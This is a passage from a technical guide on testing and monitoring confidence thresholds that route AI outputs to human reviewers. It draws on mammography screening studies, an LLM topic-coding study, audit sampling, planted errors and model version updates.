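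The same applies to groups of people the decisions affect, but measuring small groups takes a lot of data. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on nearly 116,000 past examinations from five British screening services. Only 21 of the women with cancer were in the mixed-ethnicity group, too few for a reliable comparison. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring, to within 5 percentage points, the share of cancers the system finds takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. If a group is too small, the organisation should report that it doesn't know how well the model works for that group and keep reviewing the group's cases.

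### Eight set-ups of one model

The tests have to use the same prompt, output format and score-extraction software as the live process. *Beyond Accuracy*, Yorke's study of prime minister's questions, shows how much these details can matter. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions by topic, and Yorke measured its accuracy as agreement with human coders' labels.

The default set-up gave the model full descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six examples. Two other set-ups gave it less guidance, two required reasoning before the label, two added the historical period or the speaker's party, and one allowed a free-text answer.

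Accuracy ranged from 68.2% with free text to 70.3% with the historical period, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But different set-ups gave different labels to 291 of the 1,199 questions with complete results (24.3%). Some of this is ordinary variation between runs. When Yorke repeated the default set-up five times, pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. The alternatives disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels. This comparison is rough because Yorke ran the repeats about five months later, and the model may have changed.

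All eight set-ups gave the same label to the other 908 questions, but that label contradicted the human coding on 191 of them. Agreement was still informative, since the default set-up matched the coders on 79.0% of the unanimous questions and only about 40% of the others. An organisation that tested the model only on unanimous questions would report an accuracy of 79.0% instead of 69.6%, even though the labels were no better.

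The simulated review rule used a threshold of 0.99. To calculate the score, Yorke's program selected one token in the output and took the highest probability of any valid topic code at that point. If the model starts with the code, the score measures how strongly it favours that code. If it writes reasoning or other text first, the selected token may come before the answer, so the score may have little to do with the final label.

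The rule flagged 36.0% of answers in the default set-up. Across all eight set-ups, the share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The lowest share came from a set-up that asked for step-by-step reasoning, where nearly all confidence scores were close to 1, even when the label contradicted the human coding.

The scores from the default set-up were not calibrated probabilities of a correct answer. Only 83.6% of answers scored 0.99 or higher matched the human coding, while calibration would require at least 99%. Nobody had adjusted the scores to fit the model's record of right and wrong answers.

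Nobody reviewed the flagged answers, so the study can't show how accurate the results would have been after review. In the default setup, perfect reviewers would have raised accuracy from 69.6% to about 89.5%, while reviewers who always accepted the model's label would have left it unchanged. With step-by-step reasoning, even perfect reviewers could have raised accuracy only from 68.5% to about 69%, because they would have seen so few answers.

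These results come from one task and one model, and Yorke had usable data for only eight of the 17 set-ups she ran. The differences may be larger or smaller in other work, but anyone who changes a prompt or output format should check how many cases the threshold now selects and how many errors are among them.

### Uncertain reference labels

A label that differs from the human coders' label is not always clearly wrong. On 8 March 2006, a member of parliament asked the prime minister to support women facing violence from their partners, and described a refuge in financial crisis. The coders labelled the question "Law and Crime". Five of Yorke's set-ups agreed, and three chose "Social Welfare", which is also a reasonable reading. For cases like this, the reference data can record more than one acceptable label.

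Reference labels can also be wrong, and this matters most when the model is accurate. Suppose a model gets 2% of yes-or-no cases wrong, the reference labels are wrong in 3%, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The model will disagree with the labels in about 4.9% of cases, and the label will be wrong in 60% of those disagreements. An organisation that treated the labels as correct would conclude that the model makes more than twice as many errors as it does.

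Two people should label each test case independently, and an expert should settle their disagreements. Experts should also recheck the cases where the model and the label differ, and some where they agree. If they recheck only the differences, they will correct labelling errors that the model didn't make but miss those it also made.

### Choosing a threshold and testing it

If staff try many thresholds on the same cases, the best result will be partly due to luck, so they should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure its results on another. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues instead used the same sentences for both.

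The two sets should not share near-identical cases, such as invoices from the same supplier with different dates. It is also better to choose the threshold on older cases and test it on newer ones, because the live process will always handle cases newer than those used to set its threshold. Kelly and colleagues chose their thresholds on data from an earlier period, and no woman appeared in both sets.

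Staff should also test nearby thresholds, since a small change can have a large effect. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), the cost of a review implied a threshold of 0.90 for a set of mathematics problems. Recalibration lowered one model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the threshold. The share of answers accepted without review fell from 73.0% to zero, which in a real organisation would suddenly send all the work to reviewers.

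A test should always compare the cost of routing with the cost of accepting all of the model's decisions. In the moderation study by Bachar and colleagues, accepting all of GPT-4o mini's decisions cost $127, while the cheapest routing rule based on a single signal cost $132. Their method overstates the savings from review, as an earlier section explained. If each caught error counts only once, the routing rule cost as much as 245 errors, compared with 150 without review.

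Ciurescu and colleagues point out that an AI system's effect on screening workload depends on the threshold the operator chooses. A supplier's claim that its system cuts readings by 40% therefore means little unless the supplier also states how many cancers readers find at the same threshold.

### Running the model unseen beside current practice

In an unseen run, the model scores live cases while people decide them as usual, without seeing its output. The organisation can then count how many cases the threshold would select and check whether the software works with real files before any decision depends on the model's output.

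Kelly and colleagues did this at 12 British screening sites with 9,266 examinations. They had chosen the threshold using data mostly from 2016, but the unseen run started in late 2023. The model discriminated as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both old and new images. But the threshold no longer worked as intended. After about two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

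The researchers had decided in advance that the system's recall rate should be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and that the expected number of cases needing a further decision by a panel should stay below 2.5 times the usual number. After they raised the threshold, the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0% at the two services. The first reader's rate was 4.7% at both, so the second service was still well above the recall limit. In real use, many healthy women would have faced unnecessary further tests.

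Newer equipment was one likely cause. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer type of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older type from the same manufacturer. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that using a different threshold for each type of machine cut the number of mammograms the AI flagged by nearly a third. Even then, at least twice as many cases as usual would have gone to radiologists for joint discussion.

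Recall rates are available within days, while it can take years to learn which cancers the system missed. The rates are useful as an early warning, but a normal rate doesn't show that the system recalls the right women. A run with the output hidden from reviewers also can't show how they will behave once they see it.

### Comparing people, the model and routing

The next test compares four designs on similar cases: people alone, the model alone, routing, and routing with some of the model's information shown to reviewers. Cases should go to each design at random and over the same period, so that a busy week or an unusual batch doesn't affect one design more than the others. Jain and colleagues started the studies within each round at the same time, and no participant was in more than one of the ten groups that tested different displays.

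Staff can use one set of data to estimate how well the first three designs would perform. If people decide every case without help, staff can calculate what routing would have achieved by taking the human answer for cases below the confidence threshold and the model's answer for cases above it. But reviewers may work differently when their queue contains only hard cases, so staff should confirm the result by actually routing cases. Testing the effect of information displayed to reviewers always requires new human decisions. To find out whether reviewers are merely following the score, the organisation can hide or vary it, as the previous section described.

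Accuracy alone is not enough to choose between the designs. Suppose the running example has 1,000 payments. A review costs €5, or €7 if reviewers also read evidence the model has found. An ordinary error costs €50, and sending money to the wrong account costs €2,000. The results might look like this:

| Design | Accuracy | Reviews | Ordinary errors | Severe errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
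| People alone | 95.0% | 1,000 | 49 | 1 | €9,450 |
| Model alone | 88.0% | 0 | 116 | 4 | €13,800 |
| Routing | 95.0% | 200 | 47 | 3 | €9,350 |
| Routing with evidence shown | 95.4% | 200 | 43 | 3 | €9,550 |

Routing with evidence is the most accurate design, but it costs slightly more than people alone and lets three severe errors through instead of one. The model was confident about those three payments, so no display for uncertain cases could have prevented the errors. If all three were among 30 payments with new bank details, a fixed rule to review such payments would cost at most about €150, and preventing a single severe error would cover that cost.

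A difference between one and three severe errors could easily be due to chance. Staff should therefore separately test the designs on past severe cases to see which designs would have caught them. These cases should not count towards the overall error rate, because they would make severe errors look more common than they are.

The comparison should also include work that the new process shifts to other stages of review. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of two human readers with the AI, the number of ordinary readings fell by 46.4%. But the AI and the remaining reader disagreed more often than two human readers had, so readings by the panel that settles disagreements rose from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time still fell by 32.1%, but a service with few senior radiologists might not have enough people for the extra panel readings.

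### Errors among cases nobody reviews

Once routing is in use, the organisation learns the right answer only for cases that people review. Suppose that each month 8,000 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and 2,000 have a confidence of 0.60. People review the 2,000 and find 800 errors. The records contain no errors among the other 8,000 because nobody has checked them. If the error rate among those answers rose from 5% to 10%, another 400 errors would go out each month without appearing in the records.

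Recalibrating the model on these records wouldn't solve the problem, because all the labels would come from answers below the threshold. Customer complaints reveal some confident errors, but mostly those that customers notice and have a reason to report, and few people report being paid too much.

Staff can estimate the number of errors among the confident answers by auditing a random sample. Suppose they check 200 of the 8,000 confident answers and find ten errors. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9.0%. The 8,000 answers therefore probably contain about 400 errors, and plausibly anywhere from 190 to 720.

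To estimate the overall error rate, staff have to weight each group's error rate by the group's size. The 800 errors among the uncertain answers and the estimated 400 among the confident ones make 1,200, or 12% of all answers. Pooling the reviewed cases would give 810 errors in 2,200, or 37%, which is too high because people review every uncertain answer but only one in 40 of the confident ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the weighted method works even when confidence is badly calibrated, because it uses confidence only to divide the cases into groups.

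The audit has to use a random sample of the confident cases. If staff choose the ones that look odd, they may find more errors, but they can't estimate the error rate for the rest. The people who check the sample also shouldn't know that the model was confident, since knowing may make them less careful.

### How large an audit sample should be

The table shows what can be concluded from different samples. When an audit finds no errors, the figure is the upper limit on the true error rate, at 95% confidence.

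| Cases checked | Errors found | What the error rate could be |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | Below about 12% |
| 200 | 10 | About 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 300 | 0 | Below about 1% |
| 1,000 | 50 | About 3.7% to 6.5% |
| 3,000 | 0 | Below about 0.1% |

The first row comes from a real project. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked the 40 items with the lowest confidence and 24 random items from the rest to validate a set of reference answers. They agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 and on all 24 others. The researchers concluded that the reference answers were about as accurate as fully manual ones. That may be true, but 24 correct items can't rule out an error rate of around 10% among the confident items.

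The sample size should depend on the decision it has to support. If an organisation would stop closing cases automatically at an error rate above 2%, it needs to sample enough cases to tell 1% from 3%. Each type of case with its own threshold needs its own sample.

Auditing fewer decisions may also fail to reduce the total amount of human review. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a rule that allows automatic decisions only when recent audits provide enough evidence that those decisions are safe. On one set of transactions, people reviewed 27.0% of all transactions when the audit rate was 5% of automatic decisions. Raising the rate to 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automatic decisions. At a rate of 30%, the audits themselves raised the total to 37.6%. On two other sets, low audit rates left people reviewing nearly everything.

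### How an update changes what a score means

A supplier's update can improve a model but make an existing threshold unsuitable. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, the system used in the MASAI trial, on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The newer version was better at separating examinations with screen-detected cancers from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.976 compared with 0.949 for the older one.

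The same scores now meant different things. Among examinations that the older version scored 8 or 9, about 4.4 in 1,000 involved a cancer that doctors found at that screening or within the next two years. With the newer version, about 3.3 in 1,000 did. The share of examinations with a score of 2 rose from 5.0% to 9.1%. A radiologist who had learned from experience what an 8 usually meant would have had to relearn it.

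Scores for individual examinations also moved in both directions. Among cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10 and 11 fell below it. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it, so the number scoring 10 went from 90 to 89. An organisation that compared only those two totals would miss the 47 individual changes.

If a screening programme sent every examination with a score of 10 to a second radiologist, the update would increase second readings by about 5%. It might also affect which women radiologists call back. Of the 3,071 women who were called back in the original screening and turned out not to have cancer, the older version gave 774 a score of 10 and the newer one gave 963 that score. Larsen and colleagues can't say whether false alarms would increase in practice, because the radiologists read the images without either version's scores. The images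 also all came from one manufacturer's equipment.

Updates to language models can have similar effects. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models that grade essays and found that strictness changed in all five comparisons between versions. Agreement with human graders improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 but got worse from 4.5 to 4.6. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), an update to a Mistral model left 93% of its scores at a single value, so a threshold could hardly have separated its cases.

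An organisation should keep the model version fixed where the supplier allows it, and store a set of labelled cases for testing updates. Before switching versions, staff can run both on these cases and compare the errors on each side of the threshold. They should run each version more than once so they don't mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update. A new version also needs a new threshold test and preferably another unseen run.

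After a model update, the new model's confidence won't reliably show which answers got worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several signals and found none that worked across tasks and models. Staff have to look at cases where the old and new versions give different answers, along with a random sample of the rest.

### Planted errors

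An audit sample measures the model's errors, but the organisation also needs to know how many of them reviewers catch. It can measure this by planting cases with known errors in the ordinary queue. The best source is the model's past mistakes, shown with its original confidence. Invented errors, such as a payment with two extra zeros, may be much easier to spot than real ones. The queue should also contain cases where the model is known to be right, to measure how often reviewers change correct answers.

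Suppose reviewers catch 32 of 40 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 91%. If they also find 64 real errors during the same period, the cases they reviewed probably contained about 80, of which they missed about 16. This calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

Planted errors should be rare enough that reviewers don't become more alert than usual. The software has to remove them before they can trigger a payment or a letter.

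Repeated tests can also show whether reviewers' performance is changing. Suppose they catch 45 of 50 planted errors on quiet days and 35 of 50 on busy days. The difference is 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 35), so the heavier workload is probably causing them to miss errors. The organisation could then reduce the daily target or hold some cases until the next day. If staff plant errors of similar difficulty each month, they can tell a decline in reviewers' skill from an increase in the difficulty of ordinary cases.

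Reviewers may also improve. In the study by Jain and colleagues, practice removed the benefit of showing evidence, so a display that passes the first comparison needs another test after some months. The best threshold also changes with reviewers' accuracy, because the cost formula depends on how many errors they correct.

### Rules for changing or suspending the threshold

An organisation should decide before launch which results will lead it to change or suspend the threshold. Otherwise, managers who need the time savings may find a reason to ignore each bad result. The values below are examples for the process with 8,000 confident answers a month.

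| What happens | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| A monthly audit of 200 confident cases finds 17 or more errors | People review all cases of that type until staff find the cause |
| Any audit finds a severe error in a case that the system closed | Automatic closure stops for similar cases |
| The share of cases below the threshold changes by more than a quarter | Staff check the inputs and the score-extraction software |
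| The model, prompt or output format changes | Staff repeat the labelled tests before the new set-up closes any cases |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 60% of planted errors | Managers reduce the workload or change the reviewers' training |
| Nobody completes the monthly audit | Automatic closure stops until someone does |

The limit of 17 errors balances false alarms against missed problems. If the true error rate stays at 5%, about 2% of monthly samples of 200 will contain 17 or more errors. If the rate doubles to 10%, about 79% of samples will reach the limit. An organisation that uses the same rule for ten types of case should expect about three false alarms a year. When errors are not severe, it may want to confirm an alarm with a second sample.

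The rule about missing audits matters because people can easily mistake a lack of evidence for good news. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a strict version of this rule for a model that looks for risks in companies' financial filings. The system handled 258 of 310 test filings automatically, with an error rate of 1.94%, but the researchers did not certify it for use because the evidence did not meet their standard.

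A confidence threshold can also adjust automatically to audit results. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which people review every case below the threshold and a random sample of those above it. Suppose an organisation wants at most 10% of the model's errors to escape review, and checks 5% of the cases above the threshold. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly, and each error found above raises it by 170 times as much. This is partly because each error found in a 5% sample represents about 20 errors among all the cases above the threshold.

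The method doesn't require calibrated confidence. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape will differ from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n,

where η controls how far the threshold moves after each error, γ is the share of cases checked above the threshold, and n is the expected number of errors the model makes. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 120/n, so the proof guarantees a result within 10 percentage points of the target only after 1,200 errors. It also assumes that reviewers always find the right answer. The method therefore suits a large volume of cases with moderate costs, and still needs planted errors to test the reviewers.

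The target of a confidence threshold is easy to misread. In the running example, a threshold of 0.90 leaves only 5% of the unread answers wrong, but those wrong answers make up a third of all the model's errors. An organisation has to decide which of these two figures it wants to limit.

Yorke notes that the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds defined in advance. The Act also requires organisations to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. In an example from UK guidance, reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A pass mark like this also needs a sample size. If reviewers accept 42 of 50 outputs, the acceptance rate is 84%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%.

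An organisation can suspend automatic closure only if it has enough people to review the extra cases. If a review takes five minutes, 8,000 extra cases a month require about 670 hours, or more than four full-time reviewers. The organisation should decide in advance which cases can wait, which need a person immediately and who can be called in to help. Without such a plan, reviewers would probably have to rush through the extra cases, which could cause new errors.
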